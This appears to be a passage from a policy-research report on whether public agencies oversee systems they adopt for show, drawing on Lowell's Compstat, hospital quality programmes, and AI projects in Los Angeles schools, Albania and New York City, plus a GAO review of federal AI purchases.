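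Lowell had mixed reasons for adopting Compstat. Its superintendent, Edward Davis, heard about Compstat from Bratton at a ceremony in New York in 1996, and one officer recalled him coming back saying "Let's have a Compstat here". About 70 percent of departments with Compstat had also attended a session in New York. But Davis had a practical need too, because Lowell had been reviewing its crime figures once a year, using statistics that could be a year old.

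Willis and colleagues broke Compstat into seven elements and judged how strongly the Lowell police had put each into practice. Every second Thursday, twenty to thirty senior staff met for Compstat, and a captain responsible for one of the city's three sectors stood beside a screen of crime maps and answered questions for up to two and a half hours.

| Element | What it asks of a department | Strength in Lowell |
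|---|---|---|
| Internal accountability | Captains answer for crime in their sectors | Very high |
| Mission clarification | Everyone knows that the goal is to reduce crime | High |
| Geographic command | Each captain runs a sector round the clock | Moderate |
| Data-driven assessment | Staff use figures to find problems and judge responses | Moderate |
| Organisational flexibility | Officers and money move to where crime is worst | Low |
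| Innovative problem solving | Captains weigh evidence before choosing a tactic | Low |
| External information exchange | The public receives information and gives feedback | Low |

Davis and his captains put the most energy into questioning and the least into follow-up. An administrator wrote a line or two about each slide for Davis's use. Nobody met afterwards to decide who would do what, and a problem raised at one meeting might not come up at the next. One regular attendee pointed to a handout that showed a 132 percent rise in vehicle break-ins and asked, "Where did it go?" At another meeting, someone suggested asking insurers to warn the owners of cars that thieves often targeted, but the idea was soon forgotten. Davis admitted that "we don't track a lot of plans for a response".

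The maps also shaped what the department noticed. Until January 1999 they showed domestic assaults separately, but officers found the number of dots, month after month, overwhelming. The department then moved these assaults into a general category, and some captains found it harder to give them the same scrutiny. It restored the separate maps in 2001, after Davis and several senior officers objected. An agency that tracks its AI on a dashboard could remove a discouraging figure for equally understandable reasons.

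Lowell did gain from Compstat. Captains knew much more about crime in their sectors and felt responsible for it. When the police wanted the city to close a run-down rooming house, analysts showed that it had generated about 300 calls in eleven months, and the city closed it in December 2000. The department used its data to identify problems and persuade others, but seldom to find out whether its own tactics worked.

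### Why the assessment was weak

Two theories of organisational reform explain this pattern differently. According to the technical theory, organisations adopt reforms to do their work better, so Lowell should have invested heavily in follow-up to learn whether patrols or arrests had reduced crime. According to the institutional theory, which goes back to Meyer and Rowan, organisations adopt reforms to look proper, so they should prefer the visible parts and avoid tests that might embarrass them.

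Lowell's strong meetings and weak follow-up fit the institutional theory better. Willis and colleagues described the meetings, with their maps and uniformed officers, as "impressive theater" that could earn a department credit with its peers, and visitors often seemed dazzled. But a department seeking credit would also be expected to publicise its programme, yet external information exchange was among the programme's weakest elements. The local newspaper had lost interest, and ordinary residents did not attend.

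A simpler explanation is that Lowell adopted whatever required the least change. Police chiefs have long wanted to fight crime and to have subordinates follow their priorities, and the two strongest elements served those wishes. Moving officers between sectors or comparing tactics systematically would have disrupted routines. A chief with no interest in prestige would probably have found the same elements easiest to adopt.

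Lowell's way of holding captains accountable also discouraged honest assessment. A captain had to arrive with a plan, because arriving without one looked incompetent. By then the captain had committed officers and reputation to it, so another officer's suggestion could sound like an attack, and colleagues kept their doubts to themselves. One person in the department compared presenting at a meeting to handing in a term paper, and another to passing a test. If a city council questioned the housing director about her AI assistant every month, she might likewise get better at having an answer ready than at finding out what it was telling tenants.

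Lowell was also short of skills and time. None of the three captains had received training in Compstat, and the analysts spent three to four hours a day typing in police reports. The analysts never checked a sample of records to see how many contained errors. They needed no permission to do so, because the department owned the records, but they had no time. The national survey also fits this explanation, since recent adopters gave improving officers' skills about half the priority that non-adopters did.

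Lowell therefore supports part of the first view. It shows that an agency can adopt a system designed for checking, appear on a survey to have adopted all of it, and still omit the step that would reveal whether its work succeeds. It does not show that a wish for prestige caused the omission, and there was no comparison department with the same staff and workload that had adopted Compstat purely out of need. The researchers found similar problems with data and overstretched analysts on several of their sixteen shorter visits to other departments, which suggests that Lowell was not unusual but does not establish the cause.

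### Quality management in hospitals

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used a far larger sample, combining survey answers with archival records for more than 2,700 American hospitals that could have adopted total quality management. In such programmes, staff measure errors and delays and use the results to keep improving how they work. The study examined how closely each programme followed the normative form, meaning the version that other organisations had come to treat as standard. It also examined two outcomes, the hospital's efficiency and its legitimacy.

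Hospitals that adopted early tended to adapt the practices to their own circumstances to become more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form. This is stronger evidence than Lowell that organisations can benefit from the same reform in different ways, and that outsiders reward a familiar version.

An organisation that adapts a programme usually has to look at its own problems first. A hospital whose patients wait too long for test results needs to find out where samples get held up before it can redesign anything, but it can set up a standard programme's recommended committees and training without finding out. Two agencies that buy the same AI assistant could differ in the same way. Both would have a policy to show an auditor, but one might have written its acceptance test from its own tenants' questions, while the other adopted the policy template its peers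 use.

The hospital study measured efficiency and legitimacy rather than checking itself, and an efficient hospital may still fail to question its suppliers. The study also distinguishes early from late adopters, but the debate over Tolbert and Zucker's cities showed that timing is an uncertain guide to motive. The hospitals that adopted early and adapted the programme may simply have had better managers, who would have run any programme well.

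### When one weakness causes both

The last objection applies to almost any comparison of agencies by motive. If understaffing leads agencies both to adopt AI for appearance and to check it little, the two will occur together even if neither causes the other. Other factors can also hide a real effect.

Both cases in the table are invented. Each has 100 well-staffed agencies and 100 thinly staffed ones, and each agency buys one system. In the first case, well-staffed agencies test 80 percent of their systems and thinly staffed ones test 20 percent, whatever their reasons for buying. In the second, buying for show lowers the testing rate by 20 percentage points in both groups.

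| Case | Agencies | Tested, bought for show | Tested, bought for need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motive has no effect, and thinly staffed agencies buy for show more often | Well staffed | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| | Thinly staffed | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| | All | 28 of 80 (35%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| 2. Motive lowers testing, and well-staffed agencies buy for show more often | Well staffed | 36 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
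| | Thinly staffed | 2 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| | All | 38 of 80 (48%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

A researcher who looked only at the totals would wrongly attribute the 25-point gap in the first case to prestige, and would wrongly conclude that prestige had no effect in the second, where there is almost no gap. Comparing agencies with similar staffing gives the right answer in both cases.

It is unclear which case is closer to real agencies. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would expect the first, since they think overloaded organisations fall back on keeping up appearances. But almost 60 percent of police departments with at least 500 officers had adopted Compstat, compared with 31 percent of those with 200 to 299. If larger agencies also have more specialists and follow fashions more readily, the second case may be common. Weisburd and colleagues, however, suspected that large departments adopted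 Compstat more often because control from the top is harder there, which makes Compstat more useful.

Adjusting for staff numbers is harder than it looks in the table, because the motive for adoption can itself affect staffing, as when a leader seeking prestige spends on licences instead of testers. Comparing only agencies with equal numbers of testers after the purchase would remove this part of the motive's effect and make prestige look less harmful than it is. Researchers should therefore record staffing before leaders start planning the purchase, then track how leaders change it.

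Factors other than staffing may also lead agencies both to adopt for appearance and to check less. When outsiders find it hard to judge an agency's results, its leaders have more to gain from appearances and fewer figures to check against. A temporary grant can have a similar effect because it pays for a visible start without guaranteeing the staff to follow it up. Federal and state grants funded Lowell's civilian analysts, who had little job security, and Davis worried about whether the unit could continue. An agency that launches an AI system with a one-year grant may stop testing when the grant ends, even if it had sincere reasons for buying the system.

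### What carries over to AI from a vendor

Lowell's lack of follow-up carries over most directly to AI systems. An agency can find faults in a system and discuss them at length without ever learning whether the vendor fixed them. An auditor can detect this without any knowledge of the model by checking whether the faults listed in one month's minutes appear in the next month's. If they have disappeared without an explanation, the agency is not supervising its vendor effectively, whatever its policy requires.

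Agencies buying AI are probably also rewarded for using standard forms, as hospitals were. Funders and auditors recognise existing model policies, inventories and assessment forms, but they may give an agency no extra credit for a test tailored to tenants' questions if they have never seen one. Standard forms do more good in AI procurement than the hospital comparison suggests, though, because several cities that use the same test and audit clause can share results and put more pressure on the vendor than any of them could alone.

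Lowell's experience of catching faults carries over less well because police could often see the faults. The department had hired Lucent Technologies to replace its electronic records system by December 1999. Lucent shut down the old system and installed a new one for dispatching officers, but technical and financial difficulties kept it from delivering the rest. This left the department without a central database, which everyone noticed at once. Staff built a temporary one from spreadsheets, and clerks fell as much as two months behind, but the regular meetings continued.

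An AI system can fail without leaving such a hole. Suppose Lowell had bought software that sorted police reports into categories and put one gang assault in five under "other". The maps would have looked complete. A captain might have noticed that an incident he remembered was missing, but not the general pattern, and he would have had no reason to ask for a sample of the software's decisions. So an agency that prefers not to look can stay ignorant more easily with AI than Lowell could with its missing database. In this respect the police study may understate the damage that a prestige motive could do.

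The Lowell case may also overstate the damage done by adopting for appearance, because the department could have repaired much of its follow-up without outside help. Someone could have kept proper minutes, and Davis could have started each meeting with last month's list, so the department's own choices mattered a great deal. A housing department that buys a vendor's assistant may want to test it as much as Davis wanted his captains to use data, yet lack the right to see error logs or receive notice of updates. Where a contract rules out most checking, agencies will check about equally little whether their motives are good or bad. Motive should matter most where an agency has the access and staff to test its system and can decide whether to use them.

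### How to test AI purchases directly

To separate motive from ability, a researcher would need agencies that all know about the same errors. She could run small pilots of one AI assistant, giving every agency identical contract terms and the same hours of expert help. After two months, each agency would receive the same report listing, say, five serious errors in the assistant's answers. The researcher would record whether the agency raised them with the vendor, whether it checked the repair, and how long each step took. Since every agency would have the list, a shortage of testers could not explain a failure to notice the errors, though it might still explain a slow response.

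Researchers cannot assign leaders a desire for prestige, but they can vary the publicity. A random half of the pilots could begin with a public launch by the agency's leaders, while the other half announced nothing until the results were in. The first group should report fewer faults if people defend what they have publicly praised, but more if publicity brings questions from journalists and opposition politicians. Either result would be evidence about the step in the first view's argument where a leader's reputation is at stake, although an agency told to hold a launch is not quite the same as one that wanted to.

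The study would have to be fairly large. If 60 percent of the quiet pilots and 40 percent of the publicised ones raised the faults, researchers would need about 95 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only ten points, they would need nearly 400 in each group. With the 120 or so OneGov orders, they would have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a 20-point gap, even if they could divide the orders evenly by motive and count several orders from one agency as separate cases.

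## What happened to supervision in three showcase projects

Until somebody runs such a trial, the closest evidence about AI itself comes from projects that leaders launched publicly and journalists later followed. Los Angeles schools, the Albanian government and New York City each launched one. For each project, the main questions are what the agency had tested when it announced the project, who could check the developer, and who found the problem.

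### Los Angeles: a chatbot named Ed

Alberto Carvalho became superintendent of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, in February 2022. By December he was describing an individual academic plan for every student, and he soon linked the idea to AI. In June 2023 the school board approved a contract worth about $6.2 million with AllHere, a Boston start-up, for a chatbot and an online portal that would bring together each student's records.

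AllHere had little experience with AI and was best known for automated messages to families, for example when a child missed school. Two other companies bid, and under the district's rules a panel would have scored the bids. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*, a senior official said after the project failed that the district was not alone in being fooled, and pointed to favourable press coverage of AllHere and its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin. Coverage from before the contract could not have assessed the Los Angeles chatbot, which did not exist yet.

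Carvalho unveiled Ed, a chatbot depicted as a cartoon sun, on March 20, 2024, in front of California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. According to CalMatters' *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*, he said, "We know it will succeed." *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports that he promised access "immediately" to 55,000 students in 101 schools, and to the whole district by the autumn. Only a small number of schools tried Ed, each with a sample of students and parents, according to the Los Angeles Times. The district would not tell CalMatters how the chatbot had performed or how many people had used it, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the district had tested before the launch.

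Within three months AllHere had furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees. The district says it switched the chatbot off on June 14, although a spokesperson promised later that month that the service would continue. The district had paid AllHere about $3 million and made no further payments. District officials say they received what they paid for, while the Los Angeles Times reports that AllHere never delivered various services in the contract. Both could be true, since half the contract money was still unpaid.

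The most serious technical criticism came from Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, whom the company had laid off in April. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his claims that the chatbot attached personal information to every request, including information about a student's brothers and sisters, and shared it needlessly with other companies. He also said that it sent seven of every eight requests to servers abroad, against the district's privacy rules, and showed reporters source code to support this. He knew of no actual breach. Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times that AllHere denied the allegations (*Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force*, 2024).

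Whiteley says that he first took his concerns to AllHere's executives, the district, its inspector general and state education officials, and that the officials did not respond. The inspector general's investigators interviewed him on July 2, 2024, the day after the education news site The 74 published his story.

The district was better placed to check its vendor than many buyers of AI. Carvalho said the contract specifically prohibited some of the practices Whiteley described. The district owned the chatbot, and AllHere depended on the district, whose contract was one of the largest assets in AllHere's bankruptcy filing. According to Whiteley, typing "Hello" was enough to make the chatbot pull in everything the district held on a student and the student's family. An engineer who could read the chatbot's requests would have seen this in minutes.

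Ownership gave the district a reason to scrutinize Ed, but also a reason to protect the chatbot's reputation. The district would receive a 2 percent royalty if other school districts bought it. A customer normally loses nothing when a vendor's product gets a bad name, but the district stood to lose royalties and be embarrassed.

### Los Angeles after the collapse

In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts that would take about three months to establish what had gone wrong. Nineteen months later, Keierleber and Moore found no sign of its findings. The inspector general's reports to the school board for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. The 74 asked the district in September 2024 for the bids and for documents on how it judged AllHere's qualifications, and 17 months later a paralegal wrote to ask whether the outlet still wanted them.

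Federal prosecutors accused Smith-Griffin of inflating her company's finances to raise millions of dollars (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The alleged victims are her investors, not the schools. The inquiry involving Carvalho is separate. The FBI has not explained its purpose, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that it at least partly concerns the chatbot contract. Agents also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a sales consultant and longtime associate of Carvalho, who says AllHere owes her a commission of $630,000, about a tenth of the contract's value.

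| Proceeding | What happened | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal case against Smith-Griffin | Prosecutors charged her in November 2024 with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft | She pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The parties asked for time in 2025 to discuss a resolution, and the court file showed no activity from late September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Federal inquiry involving Carvalho and Kerr | FBI agents carried out the searches on February 25, 2026 | Prosecutors had charged neither of them by late June 2026, and by August the authorities had not publicly tied the searches to AllHere |
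| School board's move to dismiss Carvalho | The board put him on paid leave on February 27, 2026, and sent him a letter of allegations dated June 8 | He resigned on June 21, days before a planned vote, and denies wrongdoing |

Blume (2026) reports in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that the board had unanimously given Carvalho a new four-year contract only the previous September, more than a year after the chatbot Ed failed. Evidently, that failure alone had not made the board lose confidence in him.

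The letters came out in August through a public-records request, and LAist reported on them in *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026). The board accused Carvalho of more than a dozen violations of district policy, most of them unrelated to AI. It alleged that he had accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and had attended dinners with the company while the district was choosing a supplier. His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job". They said earlier district inquiries into AllHere had cleared him, and that the outside travel was public and often discussed with the district's general counsel. Carvalho has always said he played no part in selecting AllHere. A calendar invitation shows that Kerr called a meeting about the company at district headquarters in January 2023, five months before the board's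 vote. Nobody has confirmed that the meeting took place, and Keierleber and Moore do not name Carvalho among the invitees.

Two other contracts help show how much of this was specific to showcase projects. The first involves the same district, Los Angeles Unified. Education Week (2026) describes a criminal complaint and a lawsuit alleging that a district employee secretly worked for Innive, a technology contractor, while giving it top scores in competitions for ordinary IT work. The alleged scheme came to light in April 2022, when a former colleague mentioned it to a district technician at a conference. The technician told his supervisor, who alerted the inspector general, and the employee resigned that October. So the district could act on a tip about a routine contract without a newspaper's help. But it had failed to notice the alleged fraud for at least two years, and an inspector general's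 office is more used to investigating bribes than the routing of student data.

The other contract is from Miami-Dade, Carvalho's former district, which hired AllHere in October 2022 for $1.89 million to send text messages to struggling students. AllHere abandoned that work too. In November 2024 the district moved to bar the company from doing business with it for three years, a weak penalty for a bankrupt firm, but one that put the failure on the record. AllHere failed Miami-Dade, which had bought a plain messaging service, as well as Los Angeles, which had bought a high-profile chatbot. This suggests that the collapse had little to do with why Los Angeles bought the chatbot.

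### Albania: a virtual minister for public tenders

On September 11, 2025, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. It would assess every bid independently and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, 2025). Rama argued that nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

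Until then Diella had been a chatbot that the government launched in January 2025 to help people find public services. That work did not prepare it to judge whether a road contract is honest, and the government announced no trial in which Diella had assessed real bids. Staff could have tested it on a mix of sound tenders and old ones that auditors or courts had found to be rigged, and counted how many of the rigged ones it identified.

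The results would not have supported a promise of 100 percent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a system catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 45 tenders, wrongly flag about 48, and miss five rigged ones. Somebody would have to investigate each flagged tender, so the government would still need the honest, skilled officials that the announcement seemed to make unnecessary.

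The system did little of this in practice. In August 2026, eleven months after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Rama was still saying that Diella would eventually do the work. Meanwhile, Diella had become the face of Rama's campaign against corruption as Albania seeks to join the European Union, and had "spoken" at international conferences, according to Jakes's *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. The office exists in the cabinet list while the work goes on as before, which makes it a nearly pure case of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

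The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, also runs Diella. It developed the system with Microsoft, so Albania relied on a large vendor, as New York did. Because AKSHI answers to the prime minister, it also mattered whether anyone outside his control could examine the system. Parliament had a chance to question the idea, but the session broke down after 25 minutes as opposition members banged on their desks. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but Diella has made no decisions on tenders that an auditor could examine.

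The criminal case against AKSHI's leaders concerns the agency's purchases, but the tenders in question do not include Diella's development. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors put the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. They allege that senior officials let a criminal group choose the winners of AKSHI contracts in advance and inflate the prices. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports 19 suspect procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors also allege that the group used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints.

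By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but indicted none of the accused. French police had arrested Ermal Beqiraj in July, and Albanian police arrested Ergys Agasi on August 26. Prosecutors place these two businessmen at the centre of the scheme. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of it. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations. Early in the case, Rama said "we have to wait and see", Koha reports.

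The case bears on who should run a system like Diella, but even if every allegation is true, it is not evidence of how accurate Diella is. AKSHI is itself a large buyer, so software that it helped build and now runs would assess AKSHI's own contracts. This would be a conflict of interest even if its directors had done nothing wrong. A program that assesses submitted bids also could not detect some of the alleged methods, such as threatening a rival into withdrawing a complaint.

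Prosecutors brought the alleged rigging to light, and the country's Supreme Audit Office has also criticised AKSHI's tenders, according to Alfapress' *There is no end to the abuses of the National Insurance Institute*. Nobody has reported Diella making an error on a tender, and it could not yet have made one.

### New York City: the MyCity chatbot

Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, announced the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 along with a plan for the city's use of AI. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages to answer questions from business owners. Someone opening a café, for example, has to follow rules from several city agencies and may not know which ones. The city called the chatbot a pilot and announced no target for its accuracy at the launch.

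In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that covers technology, asked the chatbot questions a business owner might ask. It answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. The law in New York forbids all three, with narrow exceptions.

The city's lawyers could have checked this chatbot by typing in questions and marking the replies, since the city writes or enforces many of the relevant rules. They needed no access to Microsoft's model and no special right in the contract. If the chatbot got one answer in five wrong, a test of 20 questions would have found at least one error about 99 percent of the time. Measuring the error rate takes far longer, as the housing department's 460 answers showed, but the city didn't need a precise rate to see that the chatbot was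 telling employers to take their workers' tips.

The site told users that answers might be wrong and that they should check them, so city staff may have tested the chatbot, seen errors and decided that a warning was enough. That would make the failure one of judgement. Such a warning leaves the checking to the people least able to do it, such as shopkeepers who ask about the law on cash because they don't know it.

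Adams admitted that some of the answers were wrong and said that the city would correct them. He also argued that a technology has to be in real use before anyone can fix its faults. The city strengthened its warnings and left the chatbot online. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and said that month that he would shut the chatbot down, as he looked for savings to close a budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars.

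Adams's argument for learning by use deserves some weight, because some faults appear only when the public starts using a system. But a list of questions written in advance would have caught the errors that The Markup found. Learning in public also does harm when a landlord acts on a wrong answer and turns a family away.

### Fraud and favouritism as rival explanations

If AllHere's founder lied about its finances, as prosecutors allege, even a careful buyer with no interest in publicity might have been deceived. Investors who had put $12 million into the company had good reason to check its accounts. Fraud would explain why the vendor disappeared, but not why the district overlooked AllHere's thin record in AI, which had not been hidden, or why Whiteley's warnings about student data went unanswered.

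Favouritism is harder to dismiss, because it would explain both a lenient choice of vendor and lenient supervision afterwards. The evidence for it consists of contested allegations that no court has tested. It can also be hard to separate from prestige. When a vendor pays for a superintendent to speak at a conference, he gets both a financial benefit and a chance to be admired. Carvalho and Smith-Griffin appeared together at several education conferences in the spring of 2024 to promote Ed, and an official who enjoyed that attention would have had a motive not to look closely even if he had paid his own fare.

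In Albania, pressure over corruption could itself motivate a prestige project, the reverse of what critics of such projects usually assume. A government under that pressure has a real problem, and announcing an incorruptible minister is an easy way to be seen addressing it. The alleged conduct of AKSHI's heads would make the problem worse, but it did not create the gap between Diella's title and its duties. In New York, corruption isn't needed to explain why the chatbot was wrong or why it stayed online.

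### How the cases fit the three views

Of the three projects, Los Angeles best fits the view that adoption for show weakens oversight, though only partly. The project was celebrated at the start of its pilot, the district would not release figures, and Carvalho, who had launched the project, was the one who promised to find out what had gone wrong. But AllHere failed before anyone could come to rely on it, so the case does not show that announcement leads to dependence. Carvalho's motives were also mixed. He wanted individual plans for students before he had a chatbot to announce, and chronic absence from school was a problem regardless of AI.

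This case is hard to explain by vendor power. AllHere was a small company with a very large customer, a contract that limited what it could do with data, and a product that the customer owned. The district had most of the rights a buyer could want but seems not to have used them in time. Its vendor was too weak to survive, a problem that gets little attention in the literature on lock-in. Thin staffing remains a possible explanation for the lack of oversight. Whiteley asked how smaller districts would manage if the second-largest district could not audit how a new product handles personal data, and there is no public record of how many people in Los Angeles had that job.

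Los Angeles offers little support for the hopeful view that adoption builds oversight. In 2013 the district set out to give an iPad to each of its roughly 650,000 students. Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, recall that teachers made little use of the tablets and that the FBI investigated the contracts but brought no charges. That public failure did not lead the district to start cautiously with Ed. But the two launches were eleven years and a change of leadership apart, and Cohen and Levinthal would not expect much learning to survive that. Ed's lessons would in any case need to be written down, and the task force that was supposed to do so has published nothing.

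Albania's Diella shows that in-house development does not by itself solve the oversight problem. A state agency developed Diella with Microsoft, so the government still had a vendor to check. The same agency was also the developer, the operator and a major subject of any future check. Prestige explains the announcement well, but the case is nearly useless as a test of whether prestige weakens oversight, because a chatbot that helps people find services needs little checking and so leaves only a small oversight gap. A larger gap could open once Diella began to score bids, depending on what oversight the government had arranged by then.

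Of the three cases, New York's is the strongest evidence against vendor power as the explanation for weak oversight, because the city already had the right answers and could test the chatbot from any computer. It is less clear that a wish for prestige kept the city from checking, since a rushed team that believed in the product could have made the same mistake. The change of mayor offers a small natural experiment. The mayor who announced the chatbot kept it for 21 months after reporters exposed its errors, while his successor, Mamdani, who had no stake in it, decided within weeks to close it. This is what one would expect if leaders defend what they have praised. But Mamdani also needed to save money and could gain by criticising his predecessor, so his decision was not a neutral judgement of the chatbot.

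Of these cases, Adams's promise to fix the errors comes closest to learning by use, but the city's warnings are easier to document than any improvement in the answers. Maven and Smart Check, Amsterdam's system for screening welfare applications, are better places to look for such learning.

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

These cases are well known because they failed publicly, so they cannot show how often prestige projects fail. Suppose agencies run 1,000 AI projects, 200 as showpieces and 800 quietly, and one in five fails in each group. If reporters hear about half of the failed showpieces (20 projects) but only one in twenty of the quiet failures (eight projects), 71 percent of the failures in the newspapers will be showpieces. Anyone relying on those reports would conclude that seeking attention makes projects fail, even though it makes no difference in this example.

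The same bias affects who appears to find the problem. Outsiders were decisive in all three cases: a former employee and the press in Los Angeles, prosecutors in Albania, and reporters in New York. But when an agency's own staff find and fix a fault before launch, the press usually doesn't report it. A fair count of who finds problems would include those projects too.

Newspapers mostly miss AI purchases that agencies make without a launch, such as one in San Diego. The city's school district bought a tool that suggests grades for students' essays as part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The board approved the contract unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items. Two members later told reporters that they had not known it included AI, so they did not know there was an AI tool to supervise. A teacher who used the tool told CalMatters that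 it saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade.

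## Whether agencies learn to oversee AI after they have bought it

If agencies learn to oversee AI after they buy it, their later AI contracts should be stricter than their first, and staff should act on the faults they find. Audit reports test this better than famous failures do, because auditors can read the contracts and examine purchases that newspapers never cover. The review that GAO published in April 2026 is the fullest source. Its cases suggest that officials do learn from buying AI, but that their knowledge often stays with the few people involved.

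### What GAO examined

From October 2024 to April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four at the Defense Department, four at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. Its staff analysed 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. They also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department about government-wide work on AI.

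GAO chose the 13 for variety in technology, contract type and stage of development, so the sample cannot show how common a problem is across the government. GAO picked the Defense Department and DHS partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so a typical agency may well have less experience.

GAO contrasted vendor-driven acquisitions with agency-directed ones, in which an agency looks for AI to meet its own need. The chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software was vendor-driven. An agency-directed purchase can be slow, but the agency has time to write terms that suit AI. A vendor-driven purchase brings new features sooner but can leave the agency with unexpected costs, or with a drifting model and no contract clause covering drift.

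An agency can be expected to learn less from a vendor-driven purchase, because it never stated a requirement to compare the results with. But agencies that directed their own purchases did not always have what they needed to check the system. The Defense Department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, both knew roughly what they wanted, the first from Maven and the second from a tool for helping communities plan for disasters, but neither could hold the vendor to it.

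### What officials found difficult

GAO grouped the officials' difficulties into six areas. It called the first three in the table strategic, because they affect a whole agency, and the other three programmatic, because they affect individual projects.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | A VA team buying AI for benefit claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share an AI tool's damage assessments with federal and state partners |
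| Slow buying procedures | VA leaders said that a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | VA's standard security terms for AI were out of date |
| Testing before and after award | FEMA could not require its planning tool's vendor to test after award |
| Pricing and overall cost | The Army received proposals of around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI licences |

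The shortage of experts makes several other problems worse. An agency needs people who know the technology both to write requirements that a product can fail and to run the tests. The DHS team that uses AI to spot unusual activity on computer networks told GAO that it relies on experts to oversee its vendor. It could not get enough data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and its work fell behind. If an agency finds its experts only after signing a contract, the contract may not let them test anything.

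The Army's case shows that an agency can refuse a vendor's terms. The licence fees would have come to more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. Because the Army had not yet signed, it was easily able to reject the proposal and begin looking for cheaper arrangements.

GAO's list of six areas is less complete than it looks. GAO started with the difficulties that officials at most of the agencies mentioned, grouped the most common ones, and then confirmed that all five agencies had them, so a problem found at only one agency would have been left out. Officials also have little reason to tell an auditor that their leaders would rather not know how a system performs. None of the six areas covers whether agencies are willing to check their systems, but interviews of this kind would probably not have revealed unwillingness.

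### How Maven's contracts changed

The Defense Department set up Maven in 2017, and its National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs the programme. Agency officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. The programme develops software in short cycles, with weekly planning meetings and 90-day stages. This works only if vendors deliver every week, so that the buyer can spot problems early when a delivery is missed. The first contracts lacked the requirements officials needed to insist on weekly deliveries.

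Officials responded by putting more precise requirements into follow-on contracts and writing clearer terms on who owns the data. When GAO interviewed them, they were adding performance metrics for the models. They also began giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to a larger purchase, and brought computer scientists, software engineers, testers and cybersecurity experts into their decisions.

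This fits the hopeful view. The same programme bought similar technology repeatedly, and its later contracts corrected a fault that officials had found in the earlier ones. It did not learn everything this way. After a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting officers about data rights, Maven's staff still said they needed more training on the subject.

The evidence is also weaker than it appears. It rests largely on what Maven's officials reported about their own work, and GAO did not say whether vendors now meet the metrics or whether the programme has withheld payment from any that did not. GAO also presented Maven as an example of a programme that had taken steps to solve its problems, so its progress is weak evidence of how the average programme is doing. Few programmes have Maven's funding or its importance to senior leaders.

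Maven also does not show that an agency can recover from buying AI for prestige, because GAO did not study motives. Officials said the department was in a hurry, but a military that fears falling behind a rival will hurry whether or not it cares about prestige. FEMA's planning team was also in a hurry. Both cases show what happens when an agency buys before it is ready, which an agency seeking prestige might also do.

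GSA is the other example of progress. For its chatbot platform, USAi, GSA officials reused contract terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases. They tested several products before awarding contracts lasting more than a year, and they chose to pay by usage instead of buying licences because they expected most employees to use the chatbots only a little. Yet GSA also accepted the maintenance chatbot without a requirement for it. Apparently, GSA teams do not automatically share what they know about buying AI.

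### Lessons that nobody wrote down

VA bought a system called SoKat to read veterans' survey answers and alert crisis responders to signs of suicidal thinking. VA dropped the system in January 2023, before it entered regular use, after officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

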